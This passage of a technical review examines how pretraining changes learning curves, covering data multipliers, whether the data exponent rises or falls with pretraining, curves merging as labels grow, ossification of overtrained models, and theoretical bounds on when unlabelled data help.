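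Multiplying the labelled data by a constant should not change that exponent. If the loss is E + A·N^(−α) + B·n^(−β), the best n grows as the budget to the power α/(α + β), and multiplying n by a constant changes only B. Pretraining on jets from ordinary quarks and gluons lowered the loss and left the exponent almost the same, at 0.474. But when the pretraining set also included jets from the decays of hypothetical heavy particles, which look more like the target classes, the exponent rose to 0.776.

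A flatter data curve would produce such a rise, because a smaller β increases α/(α + β). A larger α, meaning faster improvement with model size, would do the same. Uslu and colleagues suggest that pretrained features replace some of the parameters. They measured the loss at many points along each single-pass run instead of training a separate model to convergence at every n, and the formula for the loss fitted poorly. Even so, the two results suggest that the same network can have a constant multiplier after one kind of pretraining and a changing one after another.

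## The view that pretraining changes the slope

If the data multiplier changes with n, the pretrained learning curve has a different slope from the curve for training from scratch. Some recent work goes further and treats the exponent β as a function of p, the amount of pretraining. Experiments with language models suggest that β falls as p grows, while two theorems from 2026 give conditions under which it rises. If β falls, the base model with the most pretraining is the best choice for a small target data set but may not be for a very large one.

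### Longer pretraining and flatter curves

The evidence for flattening comes mainly from Liew and Kato (2025). In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, they trained language models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters in two stages, in more than 450 runs. The first stage always used general web text. In the second stage, they trained some models on computer code or mathematical text. They enlarged others, either by duplicating the stack of layers or by widening each layer, and then trained them on more web text. Both stages were self-supervised and used no human labels, so p and n count tokens of text in the first and second stages.

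For each fixed p, the loss followed a power law in n, and the exponent fell roughly in line with the logarithm of p. This led them to the law

error(p, n) = A·p^(−α₁)·n^(−α₂ + α₃·log p) + E

In the learning curve, B = A·p^(−α₁) and β = α₂ − α₃·log p. The factor p^(−α₁) lowers the start of the curve, because a model with more pretraining begins the second stage with more useful knowledge. The term α₂ sets the basic steepness, and the interaction term, α₃·log p, reduces it by the same amount for each tenfold increase in pretraining.

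Liew and Kato also fitted all model sizes together, with a separate term for size. The exponents below follow from those fits, with p measured in tokens.

| Second stage | From scratch | p = 1 billion | p = 10 billion | p = 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.113 | 0.105 | 0.103 | 0.101 |
| Web text, after duplicating the layers | 0.092 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.044 |

The flattening is large for the duplicated models. Ten times as much web text cuts the data-dependent loss by 19% when training from scratch, but by only 11% after 10 billion tokens of pretraining. The effect is much smaller for code. The paper gives α₃ as 0.001, and rounding in the printed coefficients could account for the whole difference from the from-scratch exponent.

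The law also implies that curves for different p converge and eventually cross. Since n^(α₃·log p) equals p^(α₃·log n), the loss depends on p through p^(−α₁ + α₃·log n). This exponent is negative when n is small, so more pretraining lowers the loss. It reaches zero at log n = α₁/α₃, where all the curves meet, and beyond that point more pretraining raises the loss. With the printed coefficients for duplicated models, the curves meet at e^29, or about 4 trillion tokens. Rounding in those coefficients alone could move the meeting point anywhere from tens of billions of tokens to more than a thousand trillion.

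Nobody has yet seen the curves cross. Liew and Kato looked for a crossing by training a 15-million-parameter model, duplicating its layers, and continuing to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but by then random variation between runs was larger than the differences they were looking for. The convergence was clearer in a larger model, grown from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. After 148 billion second-stage tokens, the version with 74 billion tokens of pretraining led the one with 9 billion by 0.0083 in loss. After 258 billion, the lead was 0.0043. If the curves were parallel, with an exponent near 0.05, the lead would still have been about 0.008. But the noise in each loss was 0.0012 to 0.0016, so this one comparison is suggestive at best.

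### How much the interaction term improves the fit

The comparison of formulas is the stronger evidence. Liew and Kato used 25 combinations of p and n, leaving out one point at a time, fitting each formula to the rest, and measuring how well it predicted the missing point. The table gives the errors, in thousandths, for models that began with 0.1 billion parameters.

| Second stage | With interaction | Without interaction | With a transfer gap | Additive |
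|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.573 | 2.095 | 2.245 | 3.913 |
| Mathematics | 1.737 | 3.147 | 3.340 | 7.443 |
| Web text, wider layers | 2.790 | 4.837 | 4.841 | 9.855 |
| Web text, duplicated layers | 2.845 | 7.818 | 7.748 | 10.323 |

The interaction term reduced the error by a quarter on code and by almost two thirds on duplicated models. It adds a constant to the formula, which increases the risk of overfitting, but testing the formula on left-out points gives some protection against this. The term also helped when a quarter of the second-stage data was web text from the first stage, which is a common way to stop a model from forgetting what it has learned.

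Liew and Kato tested one version of the view that pretraining acts like extra data, using a formula that depends only on p + n. Its error on code was 21.3 thousandths, far higher than that of any formula in the table. But the formula makes the implausible assumption that a token of web text is worth as much as a token of code. They did not test a version that weights the two kinds of text differently, so the result does not rule out the effective-data law, which also implies a flatter curve after pretraining.

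Some of the printed exponents are hard to interpret. For the 0.1-billion-parameter models with duplicated layers, the separate fit gives α₂ = 0.350 and α₃ = 0.017. If the logarithms are natural and p is measured in tokens, β would reach zero after about 0.9 billion tokens of pretraining, but the standard runs for this size used about 9 billion and the loss kept falling. The units may differ from those in the joint fit. The printed coefficients are therefore weaker evidence of how much β changes than the improvement in fit is that β changes at all.

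### One floor for every curve

The interaction law uses the same E for every value of p, so fitting it cannot show whether pretraining moves the plateau. The fit can also make a difference in floors look like a difference in slopes. Suppose two models both have β = 0.5, with errors of 0.05 + n^(−0.5) and 0.06 + 0.5·n^(−0.5). Assuming a floor of 0.05 for both subtracts too little from the second curve. Its remaining error then falls only from 0.06 to 0.015 between 100 and 10,000 examples, which gives an apparent exponent of 0.30.

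Something like this could have happened in the experiments. In the longest runs of the 1-billion-parameter grown model, the losses bent slightly upwards from the fitted law at large n, as they would if the true floor were higher than the fitted one. Liew and Kato accounted for the bend by capping the effective number of second-stage tokens, which halved the squared error in the tail, but they did not try a floor that depends on p. The additive formula lets the floor fall as p grows but holds B and β fixed, so its poor fit doesn't show whether a law in which both the slope and the floor change would fit.

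Pre-learned data, the S in Lin and colleagues' formula, can also make the slope look shallow, independently of the floor. It flattens the early part of the curve without changing β. With β = 0.5 and S = 30, the apparent exponent between 100 and 10,000 examples is 0.26. But such a curve gets steeper on log-log axes as n grows, whereas the long runs got shallower, so this explanation fits them less well than a misplaced floor does.

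An additive law did much better in a different two-stage experiment. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, trained language models first on short passages and then on passages of 32,000 tokens. Both stages were again self-supervised. They measured the loss only on tokens that are hard to predict without distant text. Their law has separate terms for model size, for p and for n. Fitted to smaller models, it predicted the losses of an 821-million-parameter model with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect prediction. An effective-data law with a fixed exchange rate between the two kinds of token reached 0.83, and a law in which model size alters the benefit of n reached 0.72.

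This result is a reason not to treat the interaction law as general, but it does not directly contradict the law. Qiao and colleagues did not test an exponent that depends on p, and they say that their results do not rule out interactions. They also varied p only fivefold at each model size, so β would change by only 0.005 even at the rate that Liew and Kato found for duplicated models. The constant term in Qiao and colleagues' formula was negative (−0.82 in the fit used to predict the largest model), which is impossible for a true floor under this loss. The formula therefore describes the range they tested but gives little information about the plateau.

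### Why a heavily pretrained model might learn more slowly

Liew and Kato found that models with more pretraining had larger gradients during the second stage. The gradient measures how sharply the loss changes when the weights change, and they suggest that large gradients make further optimisation harder. Other quantities that researchers have linked to a loss of plasticity (the ability to learn new tasks), such as the size of the weights and the variability of the loss during training, showed no clear trend.

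*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), by Springer, Goyal and colleagues, reports that longer pretraining on general web text can make a model worse after fine-tuning. This finding is about the level of the error, and a learning curve can rise without becoming flatter. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the damage to the usual reduction of the learning rate (the size of each weight update) towards the end of pretraining, which leaves the model where small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly.

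The fall in learning rate can't fully explain the flattening. When Liew and Kato started the second stage from checkpoints saved before that fall, adding the interaction term still reduced the prediction error on code from 2.366 to 1.371 thousandths.

They also offer a toy model that produces the logarithm. The features to be learned form a tree in which each branch splits into k others, and deeper features are rarer. The learning exponent is then λ/log k for some constant λ. If pretraining multiplies k by a small power of p, the exponent falls by an amount approximately proportional to log p. The model shows that such a law is mathematically possible, but no measurement supports its key assumption that pretraining makes the tree branch more.

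### Theorems in which more pretraining steepens the curve

The argument that pretraining steepens the learning curve is theoretical. Many earlier theorems bound the error on a target task by p^(−α) + n^(−β), where p is the amount of pretraining and n is the number of labelled examples. More pretraining shrinks the first term but does not change β. In *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) asked what a pretrained model would need for β to increase.

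Their answer is a property they call caulkability. They split the pretrained network into a feature extractor and a head, and keep both frozen. A target task is caulkable if inserting a suitable function between the two, called an adapter, recovers the correct answer to within a small error. For example, a network might have learned to recognise beds in photographs. If the features of clip-art beds have the same arrangement as those of photographed beds, but rotated and shifted, the adapter has to learn only the rotation and shift, which takes far fewer examples than learning what a bed looks like.

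The exponent depends on how simple the adapter is. Let s measure simplicity: with J adjustable parts, one can approximate the required adapter to within about J^(−s). Let h, between 0 and 1, measure how smoothly the head responds to changes in its input. For regression with squared error, and ignoring logarithms, the error above the best possible predictor is then at most about

J^(−2hs) + J/n

The first term is the error from using too simple an adapter, and the second is the error from estimating J parts with only n examples. A larger J reduces one and increases the other. They balance at J = n^(1/(2hs + 1)), which gives an exponent of

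β = 2hs/(2hs + 1)

With h = 1, β is 0.50 for s = 0.5, 0.67 for s = 1 and 0.80 for s = 2, so reducing the error tenfold would take about 100, 32 and 18 times as many labels. If more pretraining leaves a simpler adapter to learn, s increases with p and the curve gets steeper.

A second example in the paper shows why pretraining can improve the exponent as well as the coefficient B. Suppose the correct answer comes from a chain of functions. When a model is trained from scratch, the hardest function in the chain determines the exponent of the bound. A moderately smooth function of ten variables gives an exponent of 0.17, while one of a single variable gives 0.67. If pretraining has already learned the ten-variable function, only the easier one limits how fast the bound falls with labelled data on the target task.

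The theorem assumes that adapters become simpler as p grows, which is the important step. Fukuchi and colleagues give no pretraining method that guarantees this and call finding one an open problem. In their experiments, a 68-million-parameter image network worked best with a one-layer adapter, while a similar network with 26 million parameters needed a deeper one. The pretraining appears to have been supervised. The result fits the idea, but the experiment varied network size instead of p and did not measure β.

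### A method with a guarantee

*Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, fills part of that gap by proposing a pretraining method and proving a bound for the whole process. The method learns from several labelled source domains, such as different collections of images, so the pretraining is supervised. For every candidate feature extractor, it estimates how complex a head each domain would need on top of the features. It then picks the extractor whose highest estimate across the domains is lowest.

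The error above the best possible predictor is at most about

(n/log n)^(−β* + c/(log p)^γ)

Here p is the number of labelled examples per source domain, β* is the best exponent any of the candidate extractors could guarantee across all the domains, c is a constant and γ lies between 0 and 1. The exponent improves with p because more source data gives better estimates of the required complexity, so the method chooses an extractor closer to the ideal one. The improvement may be slow. If c and γ were both 1, going from a million to a billion examples per domain would raise the guaranteed exponent by only 0.024.

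Four assumptions support the result:

- The error from using too simple a head falls as a power law in the head's complexity.
- The set of candidate extractors is limited enough in size and variety to search reliably.
- The source domains are a representative sample of the possible target domains, and their number grows slowly with p.
- The noise in the labels rarely takes extreme values.

The noise assumption is standard, but the assumption about the candidate extractors is a serious gap because Fukuchi and colleagues know of no concrete set that satisfies it. The proof also covers only regression. Ordinary self-supervised pretraining has no labelled domains and does not select features by the complexity of the heads they need, so neither theorem shows that such pretraining steepens the curve. Adding a complexity penalty to four existing methods reduced errors on CIFAR-10, a set of small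 labelled photographs. This supports the penalty as a practical tool but does not show that the exponent rises with p.

Both theorems are also upper bounds. A bound with a better exponent guarantees that the error falls at least that fast, but the real curve may already have been steeper than the old bound. The researchers motivate the theorems with experiments, including the work on rendered images, in which more pretraining reduces the number of target labels needed. But in *A Scaling Law for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer*, more pretraining changes only B, the coefficient of n^(−β). A smaller B also reduces the number of labels needed, so these results can be explained without a larger β.

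### Particle jets and the division of a compute budget

In the particle-jet study by Uslu and colleagues, the exponent b describes only how to divide a growing computing budget between data and model size. Its rise from 0.483 to 0.776 after supervised pretraining on varied jets therefore does not show that pretraining steepens the learning curve. When compute grows tenfold, b = 0.483 means using about 3.0 times as much data and a model 3.3 times as large, while b = 0.776 means using 6.0 times as much data and a model 1.7 times as large.

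The value of b also does not determine the slope of the learning curve. Since b = α/(α + β), where α is the exponent for model size and β is the exponent for data, it depends only on the ratio of α to β. It is 0.5 whether both exponents are 0.1 or both are 0.5, but removing 90% of the reducible error takes ten billion times as much data in the first case and 100 times as much in the second. The rise in b from 0.483 to 0.776 means that α/β became 3.7 times as large. A steeper data curve means a larger β, which would lower b unless α grew by at least the same factor.

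The experiment compared four pretraining sets, each with about 25.6 million jets, and 12 model sizes from 3,000 to 10.5 million parameters. Uslu and colleagues estimated b in two ways, by finding the best model at each compute budget and by fitting a formula for the loss to all the runs.

| Jets used for pretraining | b from best models | b from the loss formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.483 | 0.461 |
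| Quark and gluon jets | 0.474 | 0.575 |
| Also decays into two parts | 0.735 | 0.712 |
| Also decays into three or four parts | 0.717 | 0.689 |
| All of these | 0.776 | 0.751 |

Both methods show a large change in b after pretraining on varied jets. For pretraining on the narrow set of quark and gluon jets, one method gives almost no change and the other gives an increase of 0.114. The formula fitted poorly, so the first column is probably more reliable, but the claim that narrow pretraining has no effect is less certain than the claim that varied pretraining has one.

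The varied sets were also closer to the target task, which mostly involves telling apart jets with different numbers of parts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of similarity. The value of b also differs between studies, even without pretraining. Uslu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same task with a different network that found α = 0.44 and β = 0.22, which gives b = 0.67. Their comparisons within one network are informative, but the absolute values may not apply to other networks.

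### Whether the two claims conflict

The jet results are at least as consistent with a flatter learning curve as with a steeper one. For models with duplicated layers, Liew and Kato's fits give b = 0.53 from scratch and 0.78 after 10 billion tokens of pretraining, because β falls and α rises. The close match with the jet results is a coincidence, and Liew and Kato did not directly test the best division of compute. Their fits still show that b can rise substantially while the learning curve gets flatter. In the jet experiment, larger models gained more from pretraining, which suggests that at least part of the change was in α.

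The theorems and the language experiments could both be right, because they describe different situations. The theorems concern a frozen network with a learned part inserted or added on top, and in the favourable case pretraining has learned the hardest part of the task. Liew and Kato retrained all the weights on billions of tokens. Web text may have taught their models the common patterns in code and left the rare ones, which take a lot of data to learn. No experiment has yet tested this explanation, but if it is right, the slope β rises when pretraining has learned the hard part of the task and falls when it has learned the easy part.

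For the same network, target task and training method, however, β can't both rise and fall over the same range of p. In that case the evidence favours flattening, because Liew and Kato observed it and nobody in these studies measured a β that rises with p. Small adapters don't necessarily make curves steep, either. Zhang and colleagues found that β was often lower when they trained only a small number of added parameters than when they fine-tuned the whole model. This is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee a fast rate only when a simple adapter is enough for the task.

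It is unclear whether flattening extends to tasks with human labels. The translation and summarisation experiments by Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing this, but their pretraining data varied by a factor of at most 3.4. Even at the rate measured for duplicated models, β would change by only about 0.004 over that range, whereas their fitted values were 0.087 to 0.15. They also fitted a single β for all amounts of pretraining, so they could not have detected a change in it.

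## The view that the advantage disappears as labels grow

The data multiplier r may shrink to 1 as labels accumulate. At that point pretraining saves no labels, and the pretrained curve merges with the curve for training from scratch. Under the effective-data law this would happen only gradually, but in experiments on images the advantage has vanished while both curves were still improving. In some cases r fell below 1, so pretraining increased test error.

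### Three outcomes and a measure of saved labels

Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, objected that most earlier tests of self-supervised methods used few labels or frozen features. Someone building a pedestrian detector for a car would collect as many labels as possible and fine-tune the whole network. They described three things that could happen to a pretrained network as its labels increase:

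- It keeps an advantage however many labels there are.
- It reaches the same plateau as a network trained from scratch, but with fewer labels.
- Its curve merges with the from-scratch curve before either one levels off.

A lasting advantage requires a lower asymptotic error E. If pretraining only brings the curve to the same E sooner, r stays above 1 until the curves level off. If the curves merge before then, r falls to 1 while much of the error is still reducible.

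To tell these outcomes apart, Newell and Deng define the utility of pretraining as

U(n) = n̂/n − 1

where n̂ is the number of labels with which a network trained from scratch matches the accuracy of the pretrained network with n labels. If the pretrained network reaches some accuracy with 100 labels and the other needs 500, then U(100) = 500/100 − 1 = 4. Utility is therefore r − 1. It is zero when pretraining saves nothing, and infinite when no number of labels would let the from-scratch network catch up.

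Utility cannot be computed beyond the range of the from-scratch runs. If the from-scratch network reaches its best accuracy at 100,000 labels, the highest measurable utility at 50,000 labels is 1. Newell and Deng greyed out the regions of their plots beyond this limit.

### The experiments with rendered images

Newell and Deng rendered their own images from 3D models of ten kinds of object, such as chairs, cars and aeroplanes, so that they could have as many labels as they wanted. They made 15 versions of the data set by varying the textures, colours, viewpoint and lighting. Most versions had 240,000 images, of which they held out 15% for validation and testing. The four tasks were to name an object, judge which way it faced, label each region of a scene by object type, and estimate depth.

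They compared four self-supervised methods. A variational autoencoder compresses an image and reconstructs it. Rotation prediction trains a network to predict how far an image has been turned. Contrastive Multiview Coding (CMC) learns matching descriptions of different colour channels of one image, and AMDIM does the same for two altered views. They pretrained two networks, ResNet9 and the larger ResNet50, on all the training images without their labels. The pretraining and target data therefore came from the same source, which should favour pretraining.

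The most common outcome was early merging, in which the pretrained networks lost their advantage before accuracy levelled off. Utility was large with few labels but fell towards zero for all four methods as the number of labels grew.

Because the advantage didn't last, Newell and Deng concluded that pretraining had mainly reduced overfitting, which fades as labels accumulate. If it had instead improved optimisation, by starting training from a point that leads to a better fit, it could have helped even with plentiful labels. This argument is indirect, because it is based on test accuracy and not on how well the networks fitted their training data, and it may not apply to networks that are harder to train.

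The comparison of network sizes supports it. Utility was always higher for ResNet50 than for ResNet9. With few labels, ResNet50 did worse than ResNet9 when both were trained from scratch, as expected if the larger network overfitted more, but better when both were pretrained. The number of labels at which pretraining stops helping therefore depends on the network as well as the task.

The best method also depended on the task. CMC did best at naming objects and judging their orientation, rotation prediction at labelling regions, and AMDIM at estimating depth. Results with frozen features poorly predicted how the methods compared after fine-tuning. On the most varied images, a linear classifier on frozen AMDIM features named 74.5% of objects correctly, against 32.9% for rotation prediction, yet rotation prediction saved more labels after fine-tuning. Freezing part of the network helped somewhat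 with 100 to 250 labels, but fine-tuning all of it always gave the best accuracy.

### Object detection in photographs

The same pattern appears in real photographs, although most of that evidence concerns supervised pretraining. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained networks to find objects in COCO, a set of everyday photographs in which people have outlined objects of 80 kinds. Some networks had first been trained to classify labelled ImageNet photographs, and the rest started from random weights. The score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a network finds objects and how accurately it places boxes around them.

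| Labelled COCO images | AP from scratch | AP after supervised pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

The advantage was gone by 10,000 images, although AP rose by another 15 points with more labels. Interpolating between the rows gives a multiplier of about 3.6 at 1,000 images, 1.5 at 3,500 and 1.0 at 10,000. The multiplier falls even faster than it would if pretraining were equivalent to a fixed number of extra images. Adding 2,600 images would match the multiplier at 1,000, but would still give about 1.3 at 10,000. These estimates are rough because the experiment used few dataset sizes and, at the smaller ones, used training settings tuned for the pretrained networks. When He and colleagues tuned the from-scratch network at 1,000 images, its AP rose from 3.5 to 5.4.

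With all the labels, the pretrained network's advantage disappeared only after long training. After 180,000 steps, it had an AP of 40.3, compared with 36.8 for the network trained from scratch. After 540,000 steps, they had 41.1 and 41.3. An experimenter who stopped both at 180,000 steps would have seen what looked like a lasting advantage.

He and colleagues also provide direct evidence of overfitting, which the rendered-image experiments lack. With 1,000 images, the from-scratch network eventually fitted its training data as well as the pretrained network did, but did much worse on new images. However, pretraining did not always prevent overfitting. With 35,000 images, the pretrained network also overfitted until the researchers changed its training settings.

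Pretraining still helped on PASCAL VOC, another detection data set, with 15,000 labelled images, more than the number at which the advantage had vanished on COCO. It raised the score from 77.6 to 82.7. He and colleagues suspect that VOC's smaller number of objects and categories explains the difference. VOC images contain an average of 2.3 labelled objects, compared with about 7 in COCO, so the VOC training set has about 35,000 labelled objects. That falls between the 25,000 in 3,500 COCO images and the 70,000 in 10,000.

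### Stronger training from scratch

Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, repeated the COCO comparison with a stronger network and more data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flipping or rescaling). The pretraining in the table is again supervised, on ImageNet. In self-training, a detector trained on COCO labels the ImageNet photographs, and a new detector then learns from both datasets together.

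| Share of COCO labels | AP from scratch | AP after pretraining | AP with self-training instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30.7 | 33.3 | 34.1 |
| 50% | 39.6 | 38.8 | 41.4 |
| 100% | 44.3 | 43.3 | 45.6 |

Here the pretrained curve crosses the curve without pretraining. The value of r, estimated by interpolation, falls from about 1.3 with 20% of the labels to 0.9 with all of them. With the full set, pretraining therefore had an effect similar to discarding about a tenth of the labelled images.

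Augmentation explains much of the change from the earlier experiments. On the full data set, pretraining added 0.3 AP with simple flips and crops but lowered AP by 1.0 with the strongest augmentation. The stronger augmentation raised the from-scratch score from 39.2 to 44.3 AP. Pretraining can therefore look useful simply because the from-scratch network has a poor training recipe.

Zoph and colleagues tested self-supervised pretraining only with the full set of labels. A smaller network scored 40.4 after pretraining with SimCLR, which learns to match altered views of an image, and the same after supervised pretraining. It scored 41.1 when trained from scratch. *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* reports a similar result with a different type of network. Both supervised pretraining and MoCo v3, a self-supervised method, scored lower on COCO than random initialisation.

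In that 2021 benchmark, the from-scratch networks had long training runs and strong augmentation. Pretraining still made training about four times faster, so it can be useful even where it saves no labels. Other experiments have found that some methods keep their advantage even with all the labels.

The self-training results show that the unlabelled photographs still contained useful information when pretraining on them had stopped helping. Zoph and colleagues suggest that pretraining stopped helping because it is not adapted to the task that follows. For instance, features for naming the main object in a photograph may discard its position, which a detector needs. The results of He and colleagues fit this explanation, because the networks trained from scratch had their clearest lead, about one point, on a stricter score that counts only closely fitting boxes.

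*A Comparative Study of Pre-training and Self-training* (2024) argues that such comparisons are somewhat unfair, because self-training benefits from large amounts of data and strong augmentation that unsupervised pretraining does not get. This objection weakens the claim that self-training is better, but it does not explain why pretraining did worse than starting from random weights, since those two detectors used the same labels and augmentation.

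With very few labels, the order reverses. On a PASCAL task with 1,500 labelled images, where the network must assign every pixel to an object type, Zoph and colleagues scored 41.5% without pretraining and more than 85% with it.

### When pretraining does harm

Pretraining can also make language models worse. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the weights seem to harden and adapt poorly to new data. Models with about a million parameters learned Python better from scratch than after pretraining once they had more than 100 million characters of Python to train on.

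Small pretrained models did not match models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as they needed to bring the loss within about 1% of its limit. So little of the loss is reducible by then that a lasting gap of more than about 1% implies a higher asymptotic error E, not just a flatter curve. However, the estimates of the required data were noisy, and the result shows the loss these models reached with these settings, not the lowest they could have reached.

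*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* varies the amount of pretraining, p, instead of the number of labels, and reports that more pretraining can hurt performance after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction-following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a test of science questions, although it had been the better model before fine-tuning. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

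Smaller experiments suggested a cause. The researchers pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity to noise grows, so its error after noise is added falls. Later, the sensitivity grows faster, and the error rises again. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same U-shaped error curve.

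A model may become worse at the task it is fine-tuning on, or it may forget other things it knew. Only the first raises the learning curve for the target task. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each small model, long pretraining still raised the target error on two of the six tasks and worsened forgetting, measured as error on ordinary web text, on four. Their theorem also concerns forgetting. It shows that in two-layer linear networks, forgetting eventually outweighs the benefit of further pretraining if the target task differs enough from pretraining and nothing holds the weights near their starting values. A penalty on changing the weights delays this point but makes the network worse at the target task.

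None of these experiments varied the number of labels, so they do not show that pretraining becomes harmful as that number grows. Liew and Kato's fitted curves imply that it eventually does, but nobody has observed this.

### Whether better tuning would remove the harm

Hernandez and colleagues concede that more tuning might have helped their small models. They took their settings from earlier work on training language models from scratch, and their few tests of other learning rates covered larger models with small data sets, not the cases where pretraining did harm. Tuning may also have affected the COCO result. Zoph and colleagues trained each detector until it stopped improving, but they describe one learning rate for both kinds of starting weights, and a lower one might have suited the pretrained detectors better.

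There is evidence that training settings affect how much overtrained language models forget during fine-tuning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* compared models that fitted their fine-tuning data equally well and found that those fine-tuned at lower learning rates forgot less. It also followed SmolLM3-3B, whose developers held the pretraining learning rate constant for most of the run before lowering it. Forgetting jumped when the rate began to fall, which supports the paper's view that lowering the rate causes the damage. But Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and the ones pretrained on more tokens were nevertheless more fragile, so the falling rate is unlikely to be the whole cause.

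Changing how pretraining ends can also reduce forgetting. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) used a method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. They fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models to the same loss on code. Loss on the original web text rose by about 0.1 with this method and 0.5 with the standard one. Using the method only in a last stage of pretraining cut forgetting by 31% in a billion-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter final decay also reduced forgetting, even where they made the base model slightly worse.

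These results are about forgetting, and a model that forgets less does not necessarily learn the new task better. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) is more relevant because it measured performance on the target tasks. It pretrained nine models of a billion parameters each, using three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, then fine-tuned each model on six sets of reasoning problems. At every learning rate, stronger weight decay gave better results after fine-tuning, and the model that was best before fine-tuning was not always best afterwards. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning when pretraining left out the final learning rate decay.

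So at least some of the harm comes from recipes that developers chose to get the best base model. It is unknown whether tuning could remove ossification, because none of this work gave small models far more target data than they needed and compared them with training from scratch. Better tuning might also only bring r back up to 1, without restoring an advantage.

### A threshold for the ratio of unlabelled to labelled data

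Tinati and Tu (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*, prove when pretraining should win in a simple setting. A model learns features from p unlabelled examples, keeps them frozen, and fits a linear regression on top with n labelled examples. They assume that unlimited unlabelled data would reveal features from which a linear model can predict the target exactly, apart from noise of variance σ². For large p and n, the expected squared errors are then approximately

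from scratch: σ² + σ²·d_base/n

pretrained: σ² + σ²·d_eff/n + C/p

Here d_base is the effective number of parameters that a model must learn from labels when it starts from scratch, and d_eff is the smaller number it must still learn once the features are known. C measures how much errors in the learned features hurt the final prediction. The noise variance σ² is the Bayes error of the task.

Pretraining saves labels by reducing d_base to d_eff, but it adds the error C/p. It wins if C/p is less than σ²·(d_base − d_eff)/n, which rearranges to

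p/n > C / (σ²·(d_base − d_eff))

The term C/p does not depend on n, so more labels cannot remove it. Suppose σ² = 1, d_base = 100, d_eff = 10 and C = 180. The threshold is then two unlabelled examples for each labelled one. With 10,000 unlabelled examples, the errors above σ² are as follows.

| Labels | From scratch | Pretrained | Multiplier r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.200 | 0.038 | 5.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 1.0 |
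| 50,000 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.1 |

The pretrained model levels off near 0.018 because its frozen features are slightly wrong. Fine-tuning the whole network could correct them, so the theorem does not directly apply to the experiments on COCO or Python.

The threshold can be high. In one of Tinati and Tu's examples, the model must find k useful directions among many inputs by comparing pairs of altered views. With σ² = 1, their formula gives a threshold of about 79 unlabelled examples per label for k = 5 and 286 for k = 10, regardless of the number of inputs. Noisier labels lower the threshold because they make learning everything from labels harder.

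In the rendered-image experiments, the number of unlabelled images stayed fixed while labels increased. In most of those data sets the ratio p/n was about 2,000 with 100 labels, but would be only about 2 with 100,000. By this analysis, the advantage could have faded partly because there were too few unlabelled images relative to labels, and not only because the number of labels grew. Newell and Deng have some evidence against this explanation. Pretraining on an eighth of the images made little or no difference to their results, so a larger unlabelled set might not have preserved the advantage. They did not test the explanation directly by increasing p in step with n.

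## The view that pretraining moves the plateau

A pretrained curve may start lower or fall at a different rate and still approach the same asymptotic error E as training from scratch. Whether pretraining changes E depends on whether the pretrained weights are frozen or fine-tuned. If the features stay frozen, the classifier on top can use only the information they contain, so any shortcoming in them becomes part of E. If fine-tuning retrains all the weights, labelled data can correct the features, and pretraining lowers E only when it leads to a solution that training on labels alone would not reach. The evidence that freezing can raise the plateau is much stronger than the evidence that fine-tuning might lower it.

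### Errors that add and errors that multiply

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, analysed a procedure that fits a model to p unlabelled examples, fixes it, and then trains a predictor on top with n labelled ones. Ignoring logarithms, they proved that the error above that of the best possible predictor is at most about

√(C_f/p) + √(C_h/n)

Here C_f measures the complexity of the set of possible feature extractors, and C_h that of the set of possible predictors on top of them. Training everything from labels gives a bound of √(C_all/n), where C_all is the complexity of the two sets combined. Pretraining has the better bound when unlabelled data are plentiful and C_h is much smaller than C_all. More labels shrink only the second term of the pretraining bound, as in Tinati and Tu's result.

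By contrast, Mikami and colleagues' law for fine-tuned networks multiplies the pretraining error by n^(−β), so this error shrinks toward zero as labels are added. The additive and multiplicative forms can look alike when labels are few. In this version of the running example, frozen features raise the floor from 0.05 to 0.08 but halve B, and fine-tuning reduces B by a fifth.

| Curve | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
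|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch: 0.05 + n^(−0.5) | 0.150 | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| Frozen features: 0.08 + 0.5·n^(−0.5) | 0.130 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
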